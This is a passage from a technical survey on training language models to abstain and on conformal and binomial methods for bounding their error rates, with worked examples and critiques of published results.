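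The evidence for TIAR is weak. Pan and colleagues tested it on AbstentionBench, which consists largely of questions with no good answer, and measured F1, a score that combines how often a model abstains when it should with how often its abstentions are warranted. TIAR beat TruthRL on 17 of 31 datasets, but if each method were equally likely to win on each dataset, TIAR would do at least that well more than a third of the time. The comparison rests on a single training run with 656 questions. Pan and colleagues also claim the best F1 in five of six categories, but they count ties and categories where TIAR led with only one of the two models.

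Che and colleagues propose removing abstention from training. The model answers every question and reports its confidence, and the system shows only answers whose confidence passes a threshold. The reward combines a Brier score for the confidence with extra points for a correct answer. Without the extra points, the model could earn full reward by deliberately answering wrong and reporting zero confidence. In their tests with Qwen2.5-1.5B, this training raised the answer rate from 47% to about 80% and accuracy from 43% to 69%. But they read the confidence from the model's activations, so they have not shown that the method works for confidence stated in words.

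### Comparing methods at the same answer rate

KARL and TruthRL are hard to rank because they answer different shares of the questions. Zhang, Wang and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing each abstention-trained model with a filter set to the same answer rate. Any difference in selective risk then comes from giving better answers or from choosing better which ones to withhold. They separate the two with the formula

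risk = r₀/c − A − D(1 − c)/c,

where r₀ is the starting model's error rate when it answers everything and c is the answer rate. A is the number of errors corrected minus the number introduced, divided by the number of questions answered. D is the share of abstentions on questions that the starting model got wrong.

Suppose the starting model gets 400 of 1,000 questions wrong, and two systems each answer 600. Both abstain on 280 of the 400 questions it got wrong, so D is 70% for both. The first system only filters the starting model's answers, which leaves 120 errors and a risk of 20%. The second is a trained model that also corrects 50 of those errors and introduces 20 new ones. This leaves 90 errors and a risk of 15%, an improvement due entirely to better answers.

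TruthRL's results follow this pattern. On average across three models and three sets of factual questions, 84.3% of its abstentions were on questions the starting model got wrong. A filter on the starting model reached 59.5% with log-probability as the score, 74.8% with P(True) and 84.6% with semantic entropy. TruthRL was no better than the best filter at choosing when to abstain, but it corrected more errors than it introduced in all nine combinations of model and question set.

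This suggests training the model only to be accurate and leaving abstention to a filter. Zhang, Wang and colleagues did this by training with a reward of 1 for right answers and −1 for everything else, then using a probe to score each answer. They compared it with R-Tuning, TruthRL and UCPO, which adjusts the credit for abstaining during training. All the methods started from the same models and used the same training questions. The table gives the average selective risk at each method's own answer rate.

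| Method setting the answer rate | Risk of that method | Filter on the starting model | Accuracy training, then filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 28.98% | 24.77% | 20.86% |
| TruthRL, average of three rewards | 27.45% | 31.37% | 25.96% |
| UCPO | 31.96% | 26.14% | 22.55% |

Accuracy training followed by the filter had a lower average risk than R-Tuning (by 8.1 points), TruthRL (by 1.5) and UCPO (by 9.4). Even applying a filter to the starting model, without training the model further, beat R-Tuning and UCPO.

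The result against TruthRL is closer. Accuracy training with the filter had the lower risk in 17 of 27 comparisons, but its average advantage came entirely from Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, where its risk was 5 points lower on average. On the other two models, TruthRL's risk was 0.3 points lower on average. Using semantic entropy instead of the probe as the score reduced the overall advantage over TruthRL to 0.2 points.

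Grading errors probably don't explain the results. The grading model's judgments matched people's on 91% of 300 sampled outputs, and the rate was similar for the starting, accuracy-trained and TruthRL models. Nearly all of its mistakes were correct answers that it did not mark as correct.

Jha and colleagues' results on math problems also suggest that accuracy training accounts for more of the improvement. After reinforcement learning alone, their Granite model answered every problem and got 34% wrong. Another version was first fine-tuned on data in which a random 30% of the answers were "I don't know". It abstained on 39% of the problems, but 43% of its answers were wrong.

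### Reasons to train the habit in anyway

A model that has learned to abstain can do so in a single pass, without extra software. It doesn't need the extra answers that semantic entropy requires, or a probe that must be refitted whenever the model changes. A developer who releases a model for others to run can't be sure that those people will add a filter. A filter that scores finished answers also prevents the user from reading an answer as the model writes it.

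A trained model can also point out a false premise or ask for a missing detail, while a simple filter can only show or withhold what the model wrote.

Abstention training may also have advantages in settings that Zhang, Wang and colleagues did not test. Their models had 7 to 8 billion parameters and answered from memory, whereas TruthRL had its best results on CRAG when the model could use retrieved documents.

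The two approaches can also be combined. Zhang, Wang and colleagues added a probe to TruthRL on Qwen3-8B. On two of the three question sets, the combination sometimes beat accuracy training with a filter at low answer rates, but it did worse at answer rates close to TruthRL's own. The filter can only lower TruthRL's answer rate, since it has no answer to show when the model has already abstained.

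## Conformal prediction and sets of candidate answers

Training a model to abstain can lower its error rate, but it does not guarantee a bound on the error rate for new questions. Conformal prediction does guarantee a bound, but the system must output a prediction set, which is a list of candidate answers, instead of a single answer. The bound limits how often the right answer is missing from the set. Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and their collaborators developed the method starting in the late 1990s. Multiple-choice questions are the simplest case because the possible answers form a fixed list.

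### Building a prediction set

Most applications use split conformal prediction, which needs a trained model and a calibration set of n labelled questions. The builder first chooses a, the share of questions for which the set may miss the right answer. The target for set coverage, the probability that the set contains the right answer, is then 1 − a. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the procedure, which for multiple-choice questions works as follows:

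1. For each calibration question, score the right option as 1 minus the probability the model gives it. A high score means that the model thought the right answer unlikely.
2. Sort the n scores from lowest to highest.
3. Use the score at position (n + 1)(1 − a), rounded up, as the threshold.
4. For a new question, score every option in the same way and keep those that score no higher than the threshold.

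With 99 calibration questions and a = 0.10, the position is 100 × 0.9, so the threshold is the 90th score. Suppose that score is 0.85. An option then stays in the set if the model gives it a probability of at least 0.15:

| Probabilities of options A, B, C and D | Prediction set |
|---|---|
| 0.92, 0.05, 0.02, 0.01 | A |
| 0.50, 0.30, 0.12, 0.08 | A, B |
| 0.29, 0.26, 0.24, 0.21 | A, B, C, D |

With fewer than nine calibration questions, the position for a = 0.10 lies beyond the last score, so the system has to keep every option.

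The survey *Conformal Prediction for Natural Language Processing* (Campos, Farinhas and colleagues, 2024) describes an equivalent method that gives each option a p-value. To calculate it, the system counts the calibration scores that are at least as high as the option's score, adds 1, and divides by n + 1. It keeps the options with p-values above a. If 14 of the 99 calibration scores are at least as high as an option's score, the p-value is 15/100, so the system keeps the option at a = 0.10 but not at a = 0.20.

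### Why the sets usually contain the right answer

The proof depends only on how the new question's score ranks among the others. The right answer to the new question has a score too, although the system doesn't know which option is right. With 99 calibration questions and no tied scores, the argument is:

1. The set contains the right answer if its score is no higher than the 90th calibration score.
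2. This happens exactly when the score is among the lowest 90 of all 100 scores, counting the new one.
3. If the 100 questions are exchangeable, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100.
4. The probability that the set contains the right answer is therefore 90/100.

Step 3 depends on exchangeability. If the new questions are harder than the calibration questions, high ranks become more likely and the set misses the right answer more often.

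For other values of n and a, the same argument gives coverage of at least 1 − a and at most 1 − a + 1/(n + 1). Ties can raise coverage above this range but not lower it below 1 − a.

The proof does not require the model to be accurate or its probabilities to be calibrated. A poor model still gets 90% coverage, but its sets are larger. If the scores were random numbers, the system would keep about 90% of the options on average, and the sets would be useless.

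The builder has to settle on the scoring method before calibration. If they choose a prompt because it works well on the calibration questions, those questions will tend to have lower scores than new ones, and step 3 fails. Any such tuning needs a separate set of questions.

The 90% coverage is an average over questions and does not apply to each set the system shows. For example, a set with all four options always contains the right answer, while an empty set never does. Coverage can be well above 90% for easy subjects and well below it for hard ones.

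### Variation between calibration sets

The 90% is also an average over the calibration sets the builder might have drawn. A builder normally has only one, and its threshold may be too strict or too loose. Vovk worked out how much coverage varies as a result in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (2012). If the questions are independent draws from one source and no scores are tied, the coverage from one fixed calibration set follows the distribution

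Beta(n + 1 − l, l), where l is (n + 1)a rounded down.

For a target of 90%, this gives:

| Calibration questions | Distribution of coverage | Range for the middle 90% of calibration sets | Chance that coverage is below 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Beta(91, 10) | 84.8% to 94.5% | 45% |
| 1,000 | Beta(901, 100) | 88.4% to 91.5% | 48% |

Angelopoulos and Bates consider 1,000 calibration questions enough for most purposes. A larger calibration set reduces the spread in coverage, but halving the spread takes about four times as many questions. Even with a larger set, coverage falls slightly short of the target almost half the time.

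A builder who wants more assurance can use a higher position in the ranking, which makes the sets larger. With 100 questions, using the 96th score instead of the 91st gives at least a 95% chance that coverage is 90% or more. With 1,000 questions, the same assurance requires moving from the 901st score to the 916th, which is 1.5% of the ranking instead of 5%.

These figures also depend on the new questions resembling the calibration questions. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) points out that coverage may not follow the beta distribution if the data shifts or the calibration questions depend on one another.

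### Answering only when one option remains

A system can use a prediction set to decide whether to abstain, answering only when the set contains exactly one option. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced a well-known example, KnowNo, a method for robots that take instructions in ordinary language.

Told to put a bowl in the microwave when there is a metal bowl and a plastic one on the counter, the robot works as follows:

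1. A language model proposes four possible actions, and the system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
2. The model gives each option a probability, and conformal prediction selects a set.
3. If one option remains, the robot carries it out.
4. Otherwise, it shows the remaining options to a person, who chooses one or stops the task if none is right.

The guarantee covers the robot and the person together. If the person always answers correctly, the plan can fail only when the set leaves out the right action, so the set's coverage is a lower bound on the success rate. The guarantee does not bound how often the robot is wrong when it acts alone.

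Ren and colleagues also allow for variation between calibration sets. They use 400 labelled scenarios and adjust the threshold so that coverage has a 99% chance of meeting the target. For a target of 85%, this means calibrating for about 89%.

In tests with a mobile robot in an office kitchen, the target was to have the correct plan in 85% of trials, and the robot did in 87%. It asked for help in 67% of trials. Without help, the plan was correct 62% of the time. The robot completed only 76% of the tasks because it sometimes couldn't carry out the chosen action, and the guarantee doesn't cover such failures.

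The robot acted alone in about a third of the trials, so the overall failure rate could be 15% even if about 45% of its unaided actions were wrong.

When Ren and colleagues replaced the language model, PaLM-2L, with GPT-3.5, the new model was worse and was biased towards the last two options on the list. The method still maintained its success rate, reaching 87% in a test of planning alone, but it asked a person for help 86% of the time instead of 67%.

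Tasks with several steps need a different calibration because each action affects what the robot sees next, so the steps are not exchangeable. Ren and colleagues treat a whole task as one example and score it by the step where the model gave the right action the lowest probability. In a food-sorting test with a target of 75%, the robot planned correctly in 76% of trials but needed help at least once in 92%.

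### How often single-option answers can be wrong

It is tempting to read 90% set coverage as a promise that 90% of the single-option answers are right. But the guarantee counts misses among all questions, and the misses may be concentrated in the single-option sets. If 60% of sets contain one option, up to

10% / 60% = 16.7%

of the answers given can be wrong. In an invented example with 1,000 four-option questions, both of these systems have exactly 90% coverage:

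| Options in the set | Questions | Misses by system 1 | Misses by system 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 600 | 100 | 30 |
| Two or three | 300 | 0 | 70 |
| Four | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Selective risk if the system answers only single-option sets | | 16.7% | 5% |

The limit rises as single-option sets become rarer. If only 20% of the sets contain one option, up to half of the answers can be wrong. The limit also depends on the calibration set. If an unlucky draw leaves coverage at 85% and 60% of the sets contain one option, the limit is 25%.

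*Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker, 2025) gives an extreme example with two possible diagnoses. One system gives a single correct diagnosis in 80% of cases, a single wrong one in 10%, and both diagnoses in 10%. Another gives both diagnoses in 90% of cases and a single wrong one in the other 10%. Both systems have 90% coverage, but 11% of the first system's single diagnoses are wrong, compared with all of the second system's.

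Mehrtens and colleagues say that answering only when the prediction set contains a single option, in order to raise accuracy, is an incorrect use of conformal prediction. They acknowledge that these answers are often more accurate than the rest in practice. But the higher accuracy comes from the model's confidence score, which a system could use directly without building sets.

The guarantee does limit the joint error rate. Every wrong single-option answer is also a miss, so wrong answers can't exceed 10% of all questions on average. But the guarantee doesn't limit selective risk, because that requires a different way of setting the threshold.

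With only two options, it is possible to calculate the error rate of single-option answers instead of just limiting it. A set with both options never misses and an empty set always does, so the remaining misses must come from single-option sets. Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, prove that if coverage is exactly 1 − a, the error rate among single-option answers is

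(a − share of empty sets) / share of single-option sets.

With two options per question, a = 10%, 2% empty sets and 60% single-option sets, the error rate among single-option sets is (10 − 2)/60, or 13.3%. Empty sets occur when no option is probable enough to keep. A builder can count both kinds of set without knowing the right answers, so estimating this error rate on new questions requires no new labels. For one fixed calibration set, however, the estimate is uncertain because coverage is uncertain. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues note that earlier papers had used inconsistent formulas and had not properly accounted for this uncertainty. With more than two options, the formula gives only an upper limit, because sets with several options can also miss the right answer.

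It is a mistake to apply conformal prediction's coverage requirement to a system that gives either one answer or none. *Selective Classification via One-Sided Prediction* (2020) notes that each abstention would count as a miss, just like an error. A system that abstained on 30% of questions could have at most 70% coverage, even if all its answers were right.

### Tests on language models

In early tests on language models, conformal prediction achieved the promised coverage on average. In *Conformal Prediction with Large Language Models for Multi-Choice Question Answering*, Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2023) tested LLaMA-13B on 16 subjects from MMLU, a set of academic questions. They calibrated each subject separately, sometimes with only about 50 questions, and averaged the results over 100 random splits. Coverage was close to 90% in every subject. Single-option sets were also right about 90%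 of the time in most subjects, although the method did not guarantee this. They suggested using set size to filter out poor answers.

A larger study, *Benchmarking LLMs via Uncertainty Quantification* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2024), tested open models on five tasks with 10,000 questions each. Each question had six options, including "I don't know" and "None of the above". For models with 6 to 14 billion parameters, coverage ranged from 89.6% to 95.3%. But with the basic score, only 80.4% of InternLM-7B's single-option sets on MMLU questions contained the right answer.

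Another score, called adaptive prediction sets, raised this to 92.7%. It adds up the probabilities from the most likely option down to the one being scored. If the probabilities are 0.50, 0.30, 0.12 and 0.08, the four scores are 0.50, 0.80, 0.92 and 1. This method tends to produce larger sets, so the higher accuracy may come with fewer single-option answers.

Ye and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on MMLU, where it was 82% accurate and its sets averaged 1.65 options, compared with 63% and 3.05 options for GPT-3.5. But more accurate models did not always have smaller sets. When choosing replies to a dialogue, InternLM-7B was 19 percentage points more accurate than MPT-7B, yet its sets were slightly larger.

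A recent test shows how little coverage reveals about usefulness. Mariya (2026), in *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English*, tested two small open models on multiple-choice medical questions. Across 24 combinations of model, language, target and type of probability, average coverage was within 0.6 percentage points of the target. These were averages over 100 random splits, so they confirm the average guarantee but don't show how far one calibration set might miss the target. At 90% coverage, using the models' unadjusted probabilities, the results were:

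| Model and language | Accuracy | Average options per set | Sets with one option | Sets with every option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, English | 56.1% | 2.51 | 30.3% | 33.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Arabic | 43.0% | 3.25 | 13.0% | 51.7% |
| Jais-adapted-7B, English | 36.9% | 3.36 | 5.8% | 59.1% |
| Jais-adapted-7B, Arabic | 30.8% | 3.63 | 1.9% | 58.9% |

The English questions had four options and the Arabic ones mostly four or five. The two sets also differed in subject and level, so language may not explain the gaps between the English and Arabic results.

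Because so few sets contain a single option, 90% coverage is a poor guide to how accurate those sets are. Qwen's sets missed the right answer for 9.5% of the English questions and 9.8% of the Arabic ones. If all of these misses were in single-option sets, about 31% of the single-option answers would be wrong in English and 75% in Arabic. When Qwen instead answered only the one-fifth of English questions it was most confident about, 9.8% of its answers were wrong.

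Mariya recalibrated the probabilities by dividing the model's log-probabilities by a constant, which keeps the order of the options within a question but can change how options from different questions compare. Recalibration left coverage and average set size almost unchanged but reduced the number of single-option sets. For Qwen in Arabic, their share fell from 13.0% to 4.9%. Stronger models should produce smaller sets, but a higher share of single-option sets would not guarantee that those sets are accurate.

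### When a model does not reveal its probabilities

The basic method needs a probability for every option, which some commercial models don't provide. *Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) therefore leaves OpenAI's reasoning models out of part of its medical tests.

In the models Machcha and colleagues could test, adding an explicit option to abstain generally increased set size more than removing key details from the questions did. Set size therefore depends partly on how the builder presents the choices, and any change to the options requires recalibration.

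A system can estimate the missing probabilities by asking the same question many times and counting how often the model chooses each option. Ye and colleagues sampled 50 answers per question from GPT-4, and *Conformal Sets in Multiple-Choice Question Answering under Black-Box Settings* (2025) also uses repeated sampling. This method can fail if the model never chooses the right option. Suppose this happens on 15% of the calibration questions and the score is 1 minus the option's share of the answers. The right answers to those questions all score 1, so the threshold for 90% coverage is also 1, and the system keeps every option for every new question.

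### Making the sets more useful

A different score can produce more single-option sets at the same coverage. *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* (2025) introduces one designed to do this while keeping the average set small. If this score raised the share of single-option sets from 60% to 75%, the highest possible error rate among those answers would fall from 16.7% to 13.3%, though the actual rate could still rise.

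Other systems vary the error level by question. In *CAP*, Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2025) use reinforcement learning to train a policy that chooses this level and whether to give one answer, a set of answers or no answer. They report that the policy maintains 90% coverage. Their theoretical guarantee is that the policy's measured coverage reliably estimates its true coverage, which is a different guarantee from the one the rank argument provides for a fixed error level.

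The system can also use the set to ask the model again. *Prune 'n Predict* (2025) removes the options outside the set and has the model choose from the rest. This may help the model avoid a distracting wrong option, but if the first step removed the right answer, the model can no longer choose it. The coverage guarantee applies only to the shortened list, not to the model's final choice.

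## Setting a threshold that bounds the error rate among answers

Prediction sets don't limit selective risk, so a builder who wants to limit it has to test thresholds on the calibration set. Suppose the 1,000 questions in the example are the calibration set and the limit on selective risk is 5%. It appears that the system can answer the top two groups, since these 400 answers include 18 errors, or 4.5%. But this is weak evidence that the true selective risk at that threshold is below 5%, because if it were exactly 5%, 400 answers would contain 18 or fewer errors about 38% of the time.

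Picking the loosest threshold that meets the limit on the calibration set adds to the problem, because it favors thresholds whose error rate on that set is low by chance. Lin and Dong (2026), in *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering*, tried this with a limit of 15% on two models and two sets of questions. Selective risk on the test questions exceeded the limit in 61% to 72% of random splits.

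### The exact binomial bound

At a fixed threshold, the number of errors among m accepted answers follows a binomial distribution if the questions are independent draws from one source. If k of the answers are wrong, the upper bound on the true selective risk is the value b that solves

P(k or fewer errors in m answers, if the risk is b) = δ,

where δ is the chance of a false guarantee that the builder will accept. Statisticians call this the one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound. With δ = 5%, it gives:

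| Groups answered | Errors / answers | Observed selective risk | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 / 200 | 2% | 4.5% |
| 2 | 18 / 400 | 4.5% | 6.6% |
| 3 | 50 / 600 | 8.3% | 10.4% |

If the builder chooses a single threshold in advance, the true risk is below the bound for at least 95% of the calibration sets they might have drawn. In the example, only the first group has a bound below 5%.

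This bound needs independent calibration examples, not just exchangeable ones. If the calibration set contains ten rewordings of each question, the model will usually get all ten right or all ten wrong, so 400 answers will carry much less information than 400 independent ones.

Some methods use Hoeffding's inequality instead, which has a simple formula:

upper bound = observed risk + √(ln(1/δ) / (2m)).

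The Hoeffding bound is valid but much looser than the exact bound when errors are rare. For the first group, it gives 10.7% instead of 4.5%. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) compared the two bounds on TriviaQA with a 5% limit. With the Hoeffding bound, six of the seven models had no acceptable threshold in any of 100 random splits. With the exact bound, four of the seven had one in every split.

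### Trying more than one threshold

The 5% chance of a false guarantee applies to each threshold separately, so a builder who tries five has up to a 25% chance of at least one false guarantee. The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides δ by the number of thresholds, so each of the five bounds must hold with 99% confidence. The bound for the first group then rises from 4.5% to 5.7%, and the builder can't certify any of the five thresholds at a 5% error rate.

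Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, reduce the number of thresholds with a binary search:

1. Sort the calibration questions by confidence and compute the exact bound at the middle one.
2. If the bound is below the limit, try a looser threshold. Otherwise, try a stricter one.
3. Keep halving the remaining range, and output the final threshold with its bound.

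With 1,000 questions, the search takes 10 steps, so each bound uses δ/10. This correction is smaller than correcting for 1,000 possible thresholds, but at δ/10 the bound for the first group is still 6.2%.

The search works best if selective risk falls steadily as the threshold rises. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024) point out in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* that it may not, so the search can end at a threshold that fails to keep the risk within the limit. The builder can check for this because the algorithm outputs the bound along with the threshold.

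Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the method on image classifiers with δ = 0.1%. On CIFAR-10, with an error limit of 1%, the system answered 78.6% of the test images and got 0.92% of those wrong. With a limit of 5%, it answered 96.0% and got 4.9% wrong. But the printed bounds look too tight. At the 1% limit, the system made about 31 errors on roughly 3,900 accepted calibration images. The exact formula, with δ divided among the steps of the search, gives a bound of about 1.5%, but the printed bound is 0.99%.

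*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) treats the choice of threshold as a series of hypothesis tests. For each threshold, the null hypothesis is that the risk exceeds the limit. The p-value is the probability of seeing as few errors as were observed, or fewer, if the risk were exactly at the limit. In the example, it is 2.6% for the first group and 38% for the first two together.

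The builder can avoid dividing δ by using fixed-sequence testing, which tests the thresholds in a set order, usually from strictest to loosest, and stops at the first failure. Each test uses the full δ. The procedure can certify an unsafe threshold only if the first unsafe one in the sequence passes its test, which happens with probability at most δ. In the example, the first group passes at 5% and the second fails, so the builder can certify an answer rate of 20%, half of what the observed error rate suggested.

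If the builder keeps testing after a failure, every unsafe threshold gets its own chance to pass by luck, so the guarantee no longer holds. The builder must also choose the thresholds and their order without looking at the calibration results. Dong and Shinnou suggest taking the thresholds from a separate pilot batch.

The sequence can't start too high, because a threshold that accepts fewer than 59 calibration answers will fail a 5% test even if all of them are right, and the procedure will stop before it reaches any useful threshold. Angelopoulos and colleagues also describe a version with several starting points, each with a share of δ, which helps when the builder can't tell in advance where the safest thresholds are.

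*Learn then Test* doesn't require the risk to fall steadily as the threshold rises. It also lets the builder choose freely among the certified thresholds, for example by comparing their answer rates on the same calibration set.

### Conformal risk control

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extend conformal prediction to losses other than leaving the right answer out of a set. The method requires only exchangeable questions, and its safety margin is much smaller. If no question can have a loss above B, the builder uses the lowest threshold λ that satisfies

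n/(n + 1) × average calibration loss at λ + B/(n + 1) ≤ α,

where n is the number of calibration questions and α is the limit. If the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, this simplifies to

(errors + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The formula treats the next question as if it were certain to be an error.

The proof uses a hypothetical builder who also knows the label of the new question. This builder picks the lowest threshold at which the average loss over all n + 1 questions is at most α. Since the new question could equally have been any of the n + 1, its expected loss at that threshold is also at most α. The real builder assumes the largest possible loss on the new question and so chooses a threshold at least as high. If a higher threshold never increases the loss on any question, the expected loss at the real threshold is also at most α.

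This last step requires a loss that never rises as the system abstains more. Joint error has this property because a question counts as an error only if the system answers it wrongly, and raising the threshold can turn a wrong answer into an abstention but never the reverse.

Selective risk can rise as the threshold rises. If a system gives ten answers and one is wrong, its selective risk is 10%. If a slightly higher threshold withholds one of the right answers, the risk rises to 11.1%. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that if the loss can rise with the threshold, the formula can fail, with an expected loss arbitrarily close to B.

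Their proposed repair replaces each question's loss with the highest loss it would have at the current threshold or any stricter one. This restores the guarantee but is useful only when the original loss nearly always falls. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) instead splits the proof into two parts, showing first that a steadily falling loss makes the choice of threshold stable, and then that stability controls the risk. Anyone working with another kind of loss can reuse the second part if they can establish stability some other way.

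Conformal risk control also gives a weaker guarantee than the binomial bound. Its guarantee, like the one for prediction sets, holds only on average over calibration sets and new questions, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains.

### Conformal abstention

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues apply this formula to a language model that can abstain. The loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a correct answer or an abstention, so the method bounds joint error.

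In the 1,000-question example, a 5% limit on joint error allows 49 errors, because (49 + 1)/1,001 is just under 5%. The first three groups contain 50 errors, so the system can answer slightly fewer than 600 questions. About 8% of those answers will be wrong, because the 5% limit is a share of all questions, including the unanswered ones.

The same gap appeared in tests with Gemini Pro on Temporal Sequences, a set of puzzles about when a person could have visited a place. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues compared three confidence scores. Two of them depend on how many of ten extra sampled answers the model judges to match the main one, either by comparing them one at a time or by estimating the number in a single prompt. The third is log-probability. With 3,200 calibration questions and a 10% limit on joint error, the average results were:

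| Score | Answer rate | Joint error rate | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches, compared one at a time | 88.8% | 6.5% | 7.3% |
| Matches, estimated in one prompt | 88.3% | 8.2% | 9.3% |
| Log-probability | 78.1% | 8.4% | 10.8% |

The selective risk is the joint error rate divided by the answer rate. All three scores kept the joint error rate within its limit, but with log-probability, more than 10% of the answers were wrong. On TriviaQA, where answers are short, log-probability did about as well as the other two scores.

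They also tested versions that should meet the limit with 95% confidence, but those results are hard to trust. With ten calibration questions, one version had an average joint error rate of 12.3%. Ten questions are too few for a valid bound to certify a 10% limit, so the system should have abstained on everything.

An automatic grader measures the errors, so Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues also use conformal risk control to limit the grader's mistakes. The true number of errors can't exceed the errors the grader finds plus the wrong answers it marks correct. For Temporal Sequences, they checked 100 answers by hand and chose a grading threshold at which the grader made four mistakes. The same formula gives (4 + 1)/101, or about 5%, so on average the grader should understate the joint error rate by at most about 5 percentage points. A measured rate of 8.2% could therefore correspond to a true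 rate of about 13%.

### Newer methods that target selective risk

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, argue for bounding the probability that an answer is correct given that the system answered, rather than the joint error, because everyone can see whether the system answered. Several recent methods try to bound this probability directly.

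*COIN* (Wang, Duan and colleagues) uses the exact binomial bound and accepts a threshold only if every stricter one also passes. This is fixed-sequence testing, so it controls selective risk with a chosen confidence for a calibration set of any size, if the questions are independent draws from one source. Wang and colleagues call selective risk the false discovery rate. The sequence has to start at a threshold that accepts enough answers, because if only one answer is accepted and it is right, the upper bound on the error rate is still 95%.

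With selective risk limited to 15%, Qwen2.5-14B averaged 14.2% on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions. The system kept 85% of the right answers, compared with 49% for an earlier method, conformal alignment. When only a tenth of the data was available for calibration, selective risk fell to 13.1% because the bound needed a wider margin.

Wang and colleagues measure power, the share of right answers kept, but they count it as zero in any split where the test error exceeds the limit. This lowers the power reported for the exact bound, which keeps the error close to the limit. With Vicuna-13B and a 25% limit, power was 92% with the Hoeffding bound and 79% with the exact bound, even though the Hoeffding bound is never lower than the exact one and so can't have accepted more answers.

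Dong and Shinnou also use the exact bound. Their theorem covers K thresholds fixed in advance, each tested at δ/K. But the algorithm in their paper tests every observed score as a threshold at the full δ and keeps the loosest one that passes, without stopping at the first failure. Neither their theorem nor fixed-sequence testing covers that procedure.

In their tests with LLaMA-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, a 5% limit gave an average selective risk of 4.2% and a power of 71.6%. They define power as the share of questions answered, but some of their figures don't fit this definition. For the same model on CommonsenseQA, a power of 95.5% would imply that 97% of the withheld answers were wrong. If power instead means the share of correct answers kept, as in *COIN*, the model answered about 66% of the TriviaQA questions.

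Xu and colleagues start from a chosen answer rate and calculate how accurate the answers should be, using Bayes' rule:

P(right, given an answer) = P(answered, given right) × P(right) / P(answered).

They bound the first and last probabilities with the rank argument from conformal prediction. For P(right), however, they use the model's observed accuracy on the calibration set with no margin for sampling error. If the system in the example answers 400 questions, their formula bounds selective risk at about 4.8%, while the exact binomial bound is 6.6%. The formula would therefore certify a threshold that the data can't support at 95% confidence.

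Their better contribution is a confidence score that measures how strongly the parts of the network that store factual knowledge change the model's internal representation of the text, and whether the resulting representation resembles those from earlier correct answers. With Gemma-3-4B, its AUROC was between 0.71 and 0.86 on six datasets, compared with 0.53 to 0.71 for a score based on average token probability. Across answer rates from 10% to 90%, they report that an average of 75.0% of answers were correct.

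Lin and Dong rewrite the limit on selective risk as a limit on an average loss. Each wrong answer adds 1 − α, each right answer subtracts α, and an abstention adds nothing. The average is zero or less exactly when selective risk is at most α. In the example, the first 400 answers include 18 wrong and 382 right. With a 5% limit, the wrong answers add 18 × 0.95 = 17.1 and the right answers subtract 382 × 0.05 = 19.1. The total is −2.0, so these answers meet the limit.

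This loss can rise as the system abstains more, because withholding a right answer removes its credit. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) compares two ways to fix this. The first adjusts each question's loss and keeps the guarantee for a calibration set of any size, but here it would remove the credit for every right answer, and no threshold could pass. The second adjusts only the average loss, replacing it with its highest value at the current threshold or any stricter one. Lin and Dong use the second but prove only that the bound on the error rate holds asymptotically, as the calibration set grows without end. Their proof gives no guarantee for a set of 1,000 questions.

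They compared this with other rules at a 15% limit, using 100 random splits. LEC is an earlier method that uses the same loss without the adjustment. The figures are averages over two models:

| Rule | CoQA: selective risk | CoQA: answer rate | CoQA: splits over the limit | MedMCQA: selective risk | MedMCQA: answer rate | MedMCQA: splits over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed risk, no margin | 16.4% | 59% | 64% | 16.7% | 64% | 68.5% |
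| Hoeffding bound | 11.0% | 33% | 0.5% | 10.3% | 45% | 0% |
| Exact binomial bound | 12.4% | 39% | 2.5% | 11.8% | 51% | 1.5% |
| LEC | 14.8% | 50% | 25.5% | 14.6% | 62% | 19% |
| Asymptotic rule | 14.3% | 46% | 12.5% | 13.8% | 59% | 8% |

The asymptotic rule answered about 7 more questions per 100 than the exact bound, but exceeded the limit about five times as often. With only 100 calibration questions, it exceeded the limit in 26% of splits on CoQA, a set of questions about short passages.

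These figures need checking because the rule as printed can't produce them. At a 15% error limit, each right answer counts for 0.15 toward offsetting the correction for a finite calibration set, which is about 0.85. The printed rule also requires every stricter threshold to pass, so it would accept nothing unless at least six right answers tied for the highest score.

A builder who must keep the error rate among answers under a limit with known confidence should use the exact binomial bound with fixed-sequence testing. The asymptotic rule may suit a builder who wants the system to answer more questions and can tolerate an error rate that occasionally exceeds the limit.

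### The cost of strict limits

If all m accepted calibration answers are right, the exact bound is below the limit α when

(1 − α)^m ≤ δ.

With 95% confidence, m must be at least about 3/α:

| Limit on selective risk | Accepted answers needed, with no errors |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

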